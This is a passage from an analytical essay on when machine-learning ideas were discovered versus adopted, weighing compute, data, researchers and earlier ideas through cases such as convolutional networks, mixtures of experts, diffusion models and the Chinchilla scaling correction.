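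For each paper in the sample, a text search could find the most similar work from the months before and after. Readers who did not know the dates would then judge whether any of it contained the same idea, first by the strict rule and then by a looser one. Dated code would help show that the work was independent. In a survey like Hagstrom's, authors could report how often they dropped or redirected a project after seeing someone else's preprint, since those cases leave no paper to find.

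If the true frequency is 3%, such a census of 400 papers would find about 12 multiples, with a margin of error from about 1.5% to 5%. That is precise enough to distinguish 3% from 10%, but not from 2%.

The frequency would still be hard to interpret, because fast preprints lower it and crowded topics raise it. Suppose that in a slow, quiet field, rivals find a given idea at a rate of 0.1 per year, and news of the first discovery takes a year to reach them. A second finder then gets there before the news arrives for 9.5% of ideas. In a fast, crowded field, where the rate is 1 per year and news takes a month, the share is 8%. The shares are similar, but losing the first finder would delay an idea by an average of ten years in the quiet field and one year in the crowded one.

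## The date an idea was found and the date it came into use

A census of multiple discoveries would date each idea by the first paper that stated it. Many arguments about compute use a much later date, when the idea outperformed the alternatives and most of the field had adopted it. In machine learning, these two dates can be more than 30 years apart.

### Four dates

The history of an idea contains at least four dates that a writer might use:

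- First statement: somebody publishes the idea in a form that others could use.
- First working demonstration: somebody shows it doing the job for which people now use it.
- First clear win: it beats the best rival methods in a test that supporters of both accept.
- Wide use: most people working on the problem adopt it.

An idea's *discovery date* is when someone first stated it, and its *adoption date* is when wide use began. The input thesis is about discovery dates, but much of the evidence people offer for it is about adoption.

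Mixing discovery dates with adoption dates can lead to opposite conclusions. Fukushima described convolutional networks, which recognise pictures, in about 1980, and nearly everyone in computer vision was using them by 2014. Diffusion models, which generate pictures, were first described in 2015 and were in wide use by 2022. The two ideas were therefore discovered about 35 years apart but came into wide use eight years apart. A writer who compares the adoption date for convolutional networks with the discovery date for diffusion models will find a gap of only one year, and may conclude that fast graphics processors produced both. A writer who does the reverse will find a gap of about 42 years, and may conclude that hardware hardly mattered.

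### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network looks for the same small pattern everywhere in a picture. It slides a grid of weights, say 5 × 5, across the picture and calculates a weighted sum at each position. The grid fits in 144 positions on a picture of 16 × 16 pixels. An ordinary layer with 144 outputs would need 256 × 144 = 36,864 weights, but the sliding grid needs only 25. Later layers shrink the result, so small shifts in position matter less.

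Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published a network of this kind, the neocognitron, in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1980. According to Scholarpedia, it had alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells". Fukushima reported that it recognised shapes despite changes in position and small distortions. It learned "without a teacher", so it did not use backpropagation. According to Schmidhuber (2021), Alex Waibel first combined convolution with backpropagation in 1987, for speech. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories used the same combination for handwritten postal codes in 1989. Their network trained for three days on a workstation, using 7,291 small images, and misread 5% of new digits.

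The system LeCun's team built was good enough to sell, and LeCun (2019) recalls in *Deep Learning Hardware* that by the late 1990s it was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank cheques in the United States. But by then most machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks.

Graphics processors (GPUs) revived convolutional networks. Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland wrote a fast GPU version and won four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012. In a contest on traffic signs, their network had an error rate of 0.56%, compared with 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the next-best program, from LeCun's group. Late in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition with a similar network, AlexNet. It cut the error rate from about 25% to 16%, and LeCun says almost everyone in the field was using convolutional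 networks within two years. LeCun and Schmidhuber disagree about much of this history, but both say fast GPU code played a large part in it.

### Rectified linear units

The function f in the two-weight backpropagation example is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

f(x) = max(0, x).

Most networks trained in the 1980s and 1990s used an S-shaped curve instead, such as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope is at most 0.25. Over ten layers, that slope alone shrinks the gradient to at most about a millionth of its size (0.25¹⁰). A ReLU avoids this shrinkage for positive inputs.

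Wikipedia's *Rectified linear unit* traces the function to Alston Householder, who used it in a mathematical model of nerve cells in 1941. Fukushima (1969), in *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, used it in a layered network that he simulated on a computer, as a first step towards a machine that reads handwriting. He did not train that network by backpropagation. In 2010 Vinod Nair and Hinton showed that rectified linear units improved trained networks. Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio used them to train deep networks directly in 2011, and an older Wikipedia article, *Rectifier (neural networks)*, also dates their advantage in deeper networks to that year. AlexNet then made them popular.

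The lag from 1969 to 2011 is 42 years only if the idea is the function itself. If the idea is to use the function to keep error signals from vanishing in a deep network, it dates from about 2010 and came into use almost immediately.

### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture of experts, several small networks (the experts) share a task, and a gating network decides how much to rely on each. For an input x the output is

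y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x),

where Eᵢ is an expert and the gate values gᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton published this in 1991 and tested it on telling spoken vowels apart. They wanted to stop different parts of a task from interfering with each other during training. Their training procedure ran every expert on every example, so it saved no work per example.

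In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google ran only the few experts with the highest gate values. If the values are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and the network keeps two experts, their shares become 0.74 and 0.26, and the third expert doesn't run. A network can then have far more weights than it uses at any one time. Shazeer's group built networks with up to 137 billion weights and got better translation results than the best earlier systems, with less computation. They also had to add a penalty for uneven use, because an expert that is chosen more often gets more training, improves, and is then chosen even more often.

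The method became standard in very large language models several years later. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. By 2025, most of the largest models with published designs worked similarly. Jacobs and colleagues described a gate that picks a single expert in 1991, so the modern method could generously be dated to that year, but they did not propose it as a way to limit the computation that enormous networks require.

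### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training the computer takes a real picture x₀ and random noise ε and mixes them:

xₜ = √a·x₀ + √(1 − a)·ε,

where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network sees xₜ and t and has to estimate ε. Suppose that a is 0.64, a point in the picture has the value 1 and the noise there is −0.5. The mixture is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. A network that correctly estimates the noise as −0.5 can recover the original value, (0.5 + 0.3)/0.8 = 1. To make a new picture, the computer starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps.

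Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the first diffusion model in March 2015, borrowing its mathematics from the physics of diffusing particles. It worked on small images, but GANs produced sharper ones. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method from a different branch of statistics. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel combined the two approaches in June 2020. They trained the network to predict the noise, simplified the error measure and used a better network. Their images rivalled those of good GANs. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI used diffusion models to beat the best GANs on ImageNet. Public image generators such as Stable Diffusion brought the method into wide use in 2022.

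| Idea | First statement | First working demonstration | First clear win | Wide use | Years from first statement to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1979–80 | 1989, postal codes | 2011, image contests | About 2014 | 34 |
| Rectified linear units | 1969 | 2010, in trained networks | 2011 | About 2014 | 45 |
| Mixtures of experts | 1991 | 1991, spoken vowels | 2017, translation | 2024–25 | 33 |
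| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2015, small images | 2021, ImageNet | 2022 | 7 |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Reading cheques could count as wide use in one industry, which would make the date for convolutional networks more than 15 years earlier. The four ideas are also famous for how long they took to come into use, so their lags are not typical. For comparison, Google Translate was using attention about two years after the Montreal paper.

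### AlexNet on a computer of the 1990s

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first is to count operations. A forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, each step is two operations, and training takes three times the work of a forward pass. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them, the total is about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (4.9 × 10¹⁷ using the rounded figures given here). The second is to work from the hardware. Two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, perform about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations when run for 5.5 days at a third of that speed. The two estimates agree closely, though OpenAI claims accuracy only to within a factor of two or three.

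A computer that performs 10⁹ operations a second would need

4.7 × 10¹⁷ / 10⁹ = 4.7 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 15 years. That speed is generous, since it describes a good desktop computer at the very end of the decade. LeCun says that the workstations most researchers used managed about 10 million operations a second, which would have stretched the job to some 1,500 years. The fastest computer in the world in June 1993 ran at 59.7 billion operations a second on a standard test, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. At that speed AlexNet would have taken three months, but the machine belonged to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and nobody would have lent it for three months to a student who wanted to label photographs.

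So AlexNet could not have come into wide use in the 1990s. This argument is much weaker for smaller networks. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training the Swiss group's GPU network of July 2011 took 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The same desktop, at 10⁹ operations per second, could have trained it in about ten months, which is slow but feasible.

The calculation also assumes the methods of 2012. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less, which would cut the 15 years to about four months. Part of the apparent shortage of compute in the 1990s was therefore a shortage of ideas. But researchers found many of those ideas by running many experiments on fast machines, and the most efficient network came partly from an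 automated search through possible designs.

We can't infer from the 15 years when somebody could have discovered convolutional networks. Fukushima had already published the design, and LeCun's 1989 network took only about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to train. AlexNet took roughly seven million times as much. Finding an idea and showing that it works can take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to outperform other methods with it.

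The variational autoencoder is a clearer example because two groups found it within a month of each other. OpenAI estimates that training in the original paper took less than 0.0000055 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A desktop performing 10⁹ operations per second could have done this in under a week. Affordable desktops that could run the experiment had existed for more than a decade, so if cheap hardware explains why both groups found the idea in the winter of 2013–14, it must have done so indirectly, for example by drawing people into the field.

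### Compute as an explanation of the lag

The compute explanation fits convolutional networks well, but only for the years after 1989, and it doesn't fit ReLUs at all. Taking the larger of two numbers takes less computation than calculating an exponential, so people should have had more reason to use ReLUs when computers were expensive.

A well-equipped laboratory could have trained Ho and colleagues' diffusion model in 2015, so compute doesn't explain why diffusion models became competitive only in 2020. Their network, trained on small photographs, performed about six billion multiply-and-add steps per picture, and training took 800,000 updates with 128 pictures each. The total was roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about half of OpenAI's estimate for VGG, an image network from 2014. Compute does help explain why wide use came later, because Stable Diffusion took more than 10,000 times as much.

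Mixtures of experts save compute by skipping most of a network for each word. That saving matters little when the network is small, but it became attractive once models had grown so large that running every weight for every word took a lot of compute.

Compute can also follow an idea's success. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates of training compute for 123 notable systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months and reached about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The doubling time then fell to about six months. At the earlier pace, typical systems would have matched AlexNet's training compute only in about 2030. Growth sped up because researchers started to use GPUs, and then many at once, after deep learning had given them a reason to. Chips themselves did not suddenly improve that much faster.

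Some organisations had enough compute to train AlexNet five years before it appeared in 2012. Epoch AI lists two Google language models from 2007, which predicted words from counts of short phrases, at 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, both more than AlexNet used. But the people who controlled that compute were not using it to train convolutional networks.

### Missing data and companion techniques

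Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* points out that a network with 60 million weights, like AlexNet, quickly memorises a collection of 10,000 pictures instead of learning anything general. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, and no comparable collection existed before 2009.

Handwriting recognition was one of the few tasks with large labelled datasets in the 1990s, and convolutional networks came into commercial use there on the same slow computers that everyone else had. This suggests that a lack of data held back the rest of computer vision, but reading digits is also easier than recognising objects in photographs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. Speech recognition also fits this explanation poorly. LeCun names it alongside handwriting as a task with large datasets, yet deep networks did not replace the older methods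 there until about 2009.

Some ideas are of little use until people adopt another technique. A 2022 reconstruction of LeCun's 1989 network improved little when ReLUs replaced its S-shaped curves. The network had only a few layers, so the error signal didn't shrink much as it passed back through them. Researchers had little reason to prefer ReLUs until they tried to train deep networks, and this explains the delay better than compute does. They also had a mild reason to avoid ReLUs, because a unit stuck at zero passes back no error signal, and they feared this would hamper learning.

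Diffusion models also fit this explanation. The 2020 version relied on residual connections, attention, and the U-Net, a network layout that researchers designed for medical images in 2015. It also drew on Song and Ermon's 2019 work. The original paper appeared before most of these were available.

### The hardware lottery

Total compute may matter less than whether the available machines suit a method. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses that term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. One of her early examples of an idea that lost is Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, which he designed in 1837 but never built, partly because he could not get components made precisely enough. Others rediscovered its main principles a century later, when they had electronics to test them with.

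Neural networks are Hooker's main example. An ordinary processor works through instructions one after another and fetches its data from memory through a narrow channel. Training a network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which a GPU can split into thousands of small calculations and do at once. Hooker points to a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and to a project a year later that did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave a similar reason for their own success. In a passage that Physea Labs quotes, they wrote that convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive" to apply to large images.

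LeCun trained networks with several layers on ordinary processors in 1989, so Hooker overstates the case when she writes that this simply was not possible. Special hardware was also not enough by itself. In the early 1990s Bell Laboratories built a chip called ANNA that ran convolutional networks about 500 times faster than the best workstations. It came close to commercial use, but the company dropped it for software on more general chips. LeCun blames the failure of such projects partly on their lack of flexibility, and says GPUs succeeded because they were cheap, programmable and easy to find. Even GPUs took time to produce large speedups. By Schmidhuber's figures, a 2006 GPU implementation sped up shallow convolutional networks by a factor of four, and his group's 2011 implementation sped up deep ones by a factor of 60.

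Software can also determine when an idea comes into use. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were clumsy for neural networks. LeCun and Léon Bottou started writing their own neural network software in 1987, but AT&T did not release it until 2002. Krizhevsky's team published its code, so other groups could reproduce the result almost at once.

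In the hardware lottery explanation, the adoption date depends partly on inputs, because an idea needs the right kind of compute. But it also depends on accident, because chipmakers developed GPUs to draw video games. If games had stayed simple, the world might have had about the same total compute in 2012, but neural networks might have come into use later.

This is hard to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware. Her best recent evidence is the capsule network, a 2017 image network that tracks how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. That might explain why few people use it, or the capsule network might be a weaker method. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for Transformers could put diffusion models for text at a similar disadvantage. That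 example is less convincing, because most of these diffusion models are Transformers, and they produce many words at once, which suits the same chips.

Researchers also have some influence over which hardware exists. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that they can design methods for chips that are not yet common and so create a market for those chips. This influence is probably limited to methods that already have backers. By Hooker's figures, a new chip takes two or three years and $30–80 million to produce, so manufacturers prefer to build for methods they expect to last.

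### Fashion, gatekeepers and sleeping beauties

People can also ignore a method that works. LeCun says that convolutional networks were setting records in tasks such as pedestrian detection before 2012, and that the computer vision community largely ignored the results. He was one of the researchers it ignored, so his account calls for some caution, but the 2011 contest results support it. Neglect may explain a few of the 34 years, but it can hardly explain the delay in the 1990s, when the networks could not yet handle large photographs. For ReLUs, the habit of using smooth curves probably mattered more, since trying the alternative would have taken almost no effort.

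Bibliometricians, who study patterns of citation, call a paper that goes unnoticed for a long time and then attracts many citations a *sleeping beauty*. Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara, Filippo Radicchi and Alessandro Flammini measured the effect in 2015 across some 22 million papers. Their score compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year:

B = Σ (lₜ − cₜ)/max(1, cₜ),

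where cₜ is the number of citations in year t, lₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs up to the best year. Suppose that a paper gets one citation a year from year 0 to year 9 and then 11 in year 10. The line rises from 1 to 11, so the differences are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and B is 45. A paper whose citations had climbed steadily along the line would score zero.

Ke and colleagues found that delayed recognition is a matter of degree, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. The people who drew attention to a neglected paper often worked in a different field from its author. Linnainmaa's long-neglected master's thesis on rounding errors fits this pattern. The pattern also fits the input thesis fairly well, since a new field may have the data or machines that the old one lacked.

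Citations are a poor record of use, however. One of the highest scores belongs to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a way to summarise many measurements by a few numbers. Its citations took off only in about 2002, but statisticians had been using the method for most of the twentieth century without citing Pearson. The score also misses every useful paper whose citations have not yet risen, so we cannot use it to estimate how often good ideas go unused.

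A long delay between an idea's discovery and its use does not prove that the time was wasted. KubeDojo's *The Math That Waited for the Machine* makes this point about backpropagation, whose early versions came with neither a problem that AI researchers recognised nor examples they could run.

### Which date the inputs explain

The input thesis explains an idea's first clear win and wide use much better than its first statement. Convolutional networks won contests and spread through computer vision within about three years of large labelled datasets and fast, programmable GPUs becoming available. Mixtures of experts spread when large models became expensive enough to run that it was worth skipping parts of them for each input. Adoption of the 2020 diffusion methods took two years and a great deal of compute.

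The dates when these ideas were first stated show no such pattern. Fukushima needed a computer that could simulate a small network, and Jacobs and colleagues needed little more. Compute and research effort limited only how early these ideas could be found, which is consistent with the necessity version of the thesis. There is no sign in the record that the discovery rate jumped just before they were found.

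More than one group was also close to bringing convolutional networks into wide use, which supports the thesis. LeCun notes that groups at Microsoft, Stanford and elsewhere had run the networks on GPUs before Krizhevsky did, and the Swiss group had been winning contests with them for more than a year. Krizhevsky and colleagues knew of the Swiss work by the time they published, so the two successes were not fully independent. Even so, at least one other team had the method, the hardware and a record of winning. Without AlexNet's entry in the 2012 competition, wide use would probably have come a year or two later, a short delay compared with the three decades the idea had already gone without it.

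## Which inputs set the date: compute, researchers, data or earlier ideas

By 2012 at least two teams were in a position to make convolutional networks the standard way to recognise pictures. Compute was far cheaper than in 1989, but the field also had more researchers, a large labelled collection of photographs and two more decades of published ideas. Repeated discovery can show that the discovery rate h was high, but not which input raised it, because the inputs all grew together.

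Suppose that an idea's h rises from 0.1 to 0.8 per year while the number of researchers doubles and compute grows a hundredfold. Twice as many researchers would account for a factor of two. The remaining factor of four could come from compute, from papers published in the meantime, or from both. More near-ties from the same years would not show how much each contributed. To separate the inputs, we need other evidence, such as periods when one input changed and the rest hardly did.

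Compute is also hard to pin down because it can affect a date in several ways:

- It can make an idea testable. Nobody can find out whether a method works if one trial takes 15 years.
- It can make an idea worth using, as happened with mixtures of experts once models became huge.
- It can draw people into the field, as Bahdanau thought faster graphics processors had done before 2014.

Compute sets an earliest possible date for a discovery only when it is needed to test the idea. If compute mainly makes ideas worth using, people can find them early and then neglect them.

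### The argument of Besiroglu and Erdil

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, two of Mechanize's founders, made the case for compute in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had invested in their company. They were discussing whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more hardware.

Besiroglu pointed out that methods and hardware have improved at similar rates. In traditional software, such as programs that solve scheduling problems, methods become about 30% more efficient each year, which he said roughly matches the growth in computing power. AI followed the same pattern until the deep learning era, when both sped up. He also noted that many of the big recent innovations exploit hardware. The Transformer lets a computer process many words at once, FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation so a chip spends less time moving data, and the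 Chinchilla rule of 2022 is a guide to dividing a compute budget. He added that such innovations come mostly from laboratories with plenty of chips, although FlashAttention came from Stanford University.

Patel objected that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. He also cited a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers said they would still make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their compute. If they are right, a tenfold cut in compute would roughly halve progress.

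Besiroglu distrusted such testimony because researchers like to credit an elegant idea even when it came afterwards. Erdil replied that if progress needs both compute and good judgement, either can be the bottleneck, so a well-run company can beat a richer one. A single researcher with a thirtieth of the compute would still benefit from what everyone else found with theirs. Cutting the whole industry's compute by a factor of 30 would decide the matter, but nobody has done this.

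Erdil's reply is fair, but without the missing experiment, his own position also lacks direct evidence. The growth rates could match because the same money buys chips and pays researchers. The hardware motive explains the Transformer's purpose better than its arrival in 2017, since researchers had by then been training networks on parallel chips for years.

Mechanize's later claim about GPT-4, that the necessary compute became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained the model in 2022, has a similar weakness. Mechanize shows no calculation, but a rough one is possible. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. About 60,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, which came out in 2017, could do that in three months at a third of their peak speed. At around $10,000 each, they would have cost $600 million, or a fifth of what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in a year at the time. A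 buyer willing to spend that much could have had the compute before 2020, so the two-year lag depends on the price at which one counts compute as available.

### Do the most valuable methods need large experiments?

If the benefits of the best ideas appear only in very large training runs, researchers could not have recognised those ideas before they could afford such runs. Josephson (2025) claimed in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter, that the largest advances in language models did need large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

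The article draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which Josephson co-wrote. The paper calls a method *compute-independent* if it helps about equally at every scale, and *compute-dependent* if it helps little or does harm at small scale but helps a lot at large scale. It measures the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same result. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute.

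For the Transformer, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50 from the original translation results. The smaller version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match a rival that had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and the larger one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ against 1.2 × 10²¹. They class the Transformer as compute-dependent, along with multi-query attention, a 2019 method in which all the attention heads share one set of keys and values. Multi-query attention has a training gain of about 1, but it makes generating text faster because the computer has much less to fetch from memory for each word. In the original tests, the decoder's time per token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a speedup of about 12.

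They also trained small language models of two sizes with one change at a time:

| Method | Their class | Gain at about 50 million weights | Gain at about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each word attends to only some earlier words) | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (rescales the numbers within each example) | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
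| Rotary embeddings (mark word order by rotating vectors) | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

These results do little to support the claim about large experiments. The tests included neither the Transformer nor a mixture of experts. All four gains moved towards 1 in the larger model, with those from the "independent" methods falling about as much as the gain from multi-query attention rose. The tests also measured training, whereas multi-query attention is meant to speed up text generation.

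A stronger objection is that the Transformer, the modern mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first worked in small experiments, near 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than a millionth of the largest training runs today. By the paper's own figures, the Transformer's 20- to 50-fold gain comes from runs of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Multi-query attention showed its twelvefold speedup in a translation network about the same size as the larger Transformer. The 2017 mixture-of-experts language models also took very roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, because they ran so few experts per word, though they needed dozens of graphics cards to hold all the weights.

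Even a hundred failed attempts at 10¹⁹ FLOP each would total 10²¹ FLOP, well below the 3 × 10²³ that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 three years after the Transformer. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 could have trained the smaller version of the Transformer in about five weeks, so the chips of 2017 weren't necessary either.

So small experiments were enough to find these three methods, but the methods may not be typical. A twentyfold cut in compute is much easier to notice in a small test than a 10% saving. Josephson also answers the argument that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, saying that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use hundreds of the best chips, far more than an outsider can afford. That may well be true of recent methods, most of which the companies keep secret, but it doesn't support his claim about the Transformer.

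### Old ideas that gain value with scale

Compute can still matter a great deal after an idea is discovered. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations responsible by removing the main improvements of the period from a small Transformer. They found that together these had made training less than ten times more efficient.

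They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 compute budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rule. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

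The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from small models; their largest Transformer had 29 million weights. If the two trend lines diverged 25% faster or slower than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, and one way of doing the calculation gives a far wider range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the study for "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. But even without extrapolation, the measurements show that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute and was large enough to notice in very small models.

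If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, much of the measured progress in methods came from using two ideas on a larger scale, and little of it from finding new ones. They describe a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with a fixed design and growing training compute. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but no more efficient relative to ordinary Transformers. Methods and hardware could therefore appear to advance together, as Besiroglu observed, even in years without new discoveries.

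### Why the Chinchilla correction came in 2022

The Chinchilla scaling rule is a better candidate for a discovery that had to wait for compute. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many weights and only 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. Their 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's 280-billion-weight Gopher, which was trained with the same amount of compute.

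In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which he presents as a quick post by a non-expert, the writer Steven Byrnes suggests two reasons for the delay in correcting the mistake. It mattered little until training runs became huge, and somebody then corrected it fairly soon. Finding it was also expensive, because it took many large training runs.

A formula from Gundlach and colleagues makes it possible to check the first reason. It gives the factor by which a developer who followed the 2020 rule would have overspent:

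| Training compute (FLOP) | Model of about that size | Overspending under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Larger Transformer (2017) | None to speak of |
| 2 × 10²¹ | GPT-2 (2019) | 2.2 times |
| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) | 11 times |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2022) | About 60 times |

The last row lies far beyond the experiments behind the formula, and GPT-3 did not follow the rule closely. It had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which the same calculation puts at about three times overspending. Even so, the pattern fits Byrnes's account. The error did almost no harm in 2017 but cost millions of dollars by mid-2020, and it was corrected 22 months later.

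His second reason is only partly convincing. Hoffmann's group did train more than 400 models, but later studies, which Gundlach and colleagues summarise, traced Kaplan's error to three things: his models were small, he left out the weights that turn words into vectors, and he used the same warm-up period (the early phase of training, which uses small steps) for every model. A researcher could have changed the last two in 2020 with almost no extra compute. Compute made the question urgent and large experiments made the answer convincing, but a careful researcher with a modest budget might have found much of it earlier.

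The correction also complicates the claim about GPT-4, because the compute a model needs depends on which methods its developers know. We can't say when enough compute became available without specifying those methods.

### Better data and recent papers

Researchers often call any progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic". In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren considers the term misleading because much of that progress comes from better training data.

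*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) reports an experiment by Patel and a colleague, Han, comparing the effects of newer data and newer training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a language model, and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them mostly on easy multiple-choice questions. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

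Patel and Han warn that small models benefit most from carefully chosen text, and that the newer recipes helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. Data is also hard to treat as a separate input because most of the collections are selections from the same crawl of the web, so much of the improvement came from better ways of selecting pages. The 2025 collection, for instance, relied on a program trained to predict which pages would help a model, which is an idea about data that takes compute to test.

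The reasoning models of January 2025 come close to a natural experiment on the effect of earlier ideas. DeepSeek and Moonshot published them four months after OpenAI announced o1. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models grows about 4.1-fold a year, which is 1.6-fold in four months. The number of researchers can hardly have changed in that time, but everyone now knew the approach worked. Both companies may have started before the announcement, so we can't attribute how quickly they followed entirely to it.

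The other close pairs in machine learning also had a recent shared source, which suggests that earlier ideas often set the date to within a year or two, even when compute has been sufficient for much longer. But this doesn't explain why the source itself appeared when it did, and in o1's case the explanation probably includes a lot of compute.

### Language models as extra researchers

Since about the start of 2026, language models have been able to do a good deal of research work, which has suddenly increased research effort. If effort had been the scarce input, discoveries should have become more frequent. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note from METR, which evaluates AI systems, collected public records in three areas to see whether this had happened.

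Discoveries of security flaws in software rose sharply. The OpenSSL encryption library had 6 reported flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. METR could confirm that AI helped find 18 of those 39. The data-transfer program cURL had 9 reported flaws in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. METR found that discoveries in mathematics probably increased too, though the increase is hard to measure. In 2026 AI helped settle three questions from well-known lists of open problems. One was the Jacobian conjecture, for which a mathematician and Anthropic's Claude found a counterexample in three or more dimensions.

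The third area was optimisation, where people try to make a method faster or more efficient. None of the seven series showed a clear acceleration:

| Series | What it records | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular gains since September 2025; five credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image network to 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
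| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022–2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to standard optimisation problems | Largest batches of improvements in 2019–20 |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
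| Matrix multiplication | Proven limit on how fast the work grows with the size of the tables | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 between 2010 and 2024 |

The table doesn't support the view that extra effort helps where checking an idea takes little compute, as with a software flaw, and that compute limits progress elsewhere. A CIFAR-10 run takes about two seconds on one chip, and the limit on matrix multiplication needs a proof and no experiments. Some of these problems may have little room left for improvement, or current models may be worse at them than at finding flaws. Some series are also updated too rarely to have shown a change. Gurobi's, for example, is annual and ended in 2025.

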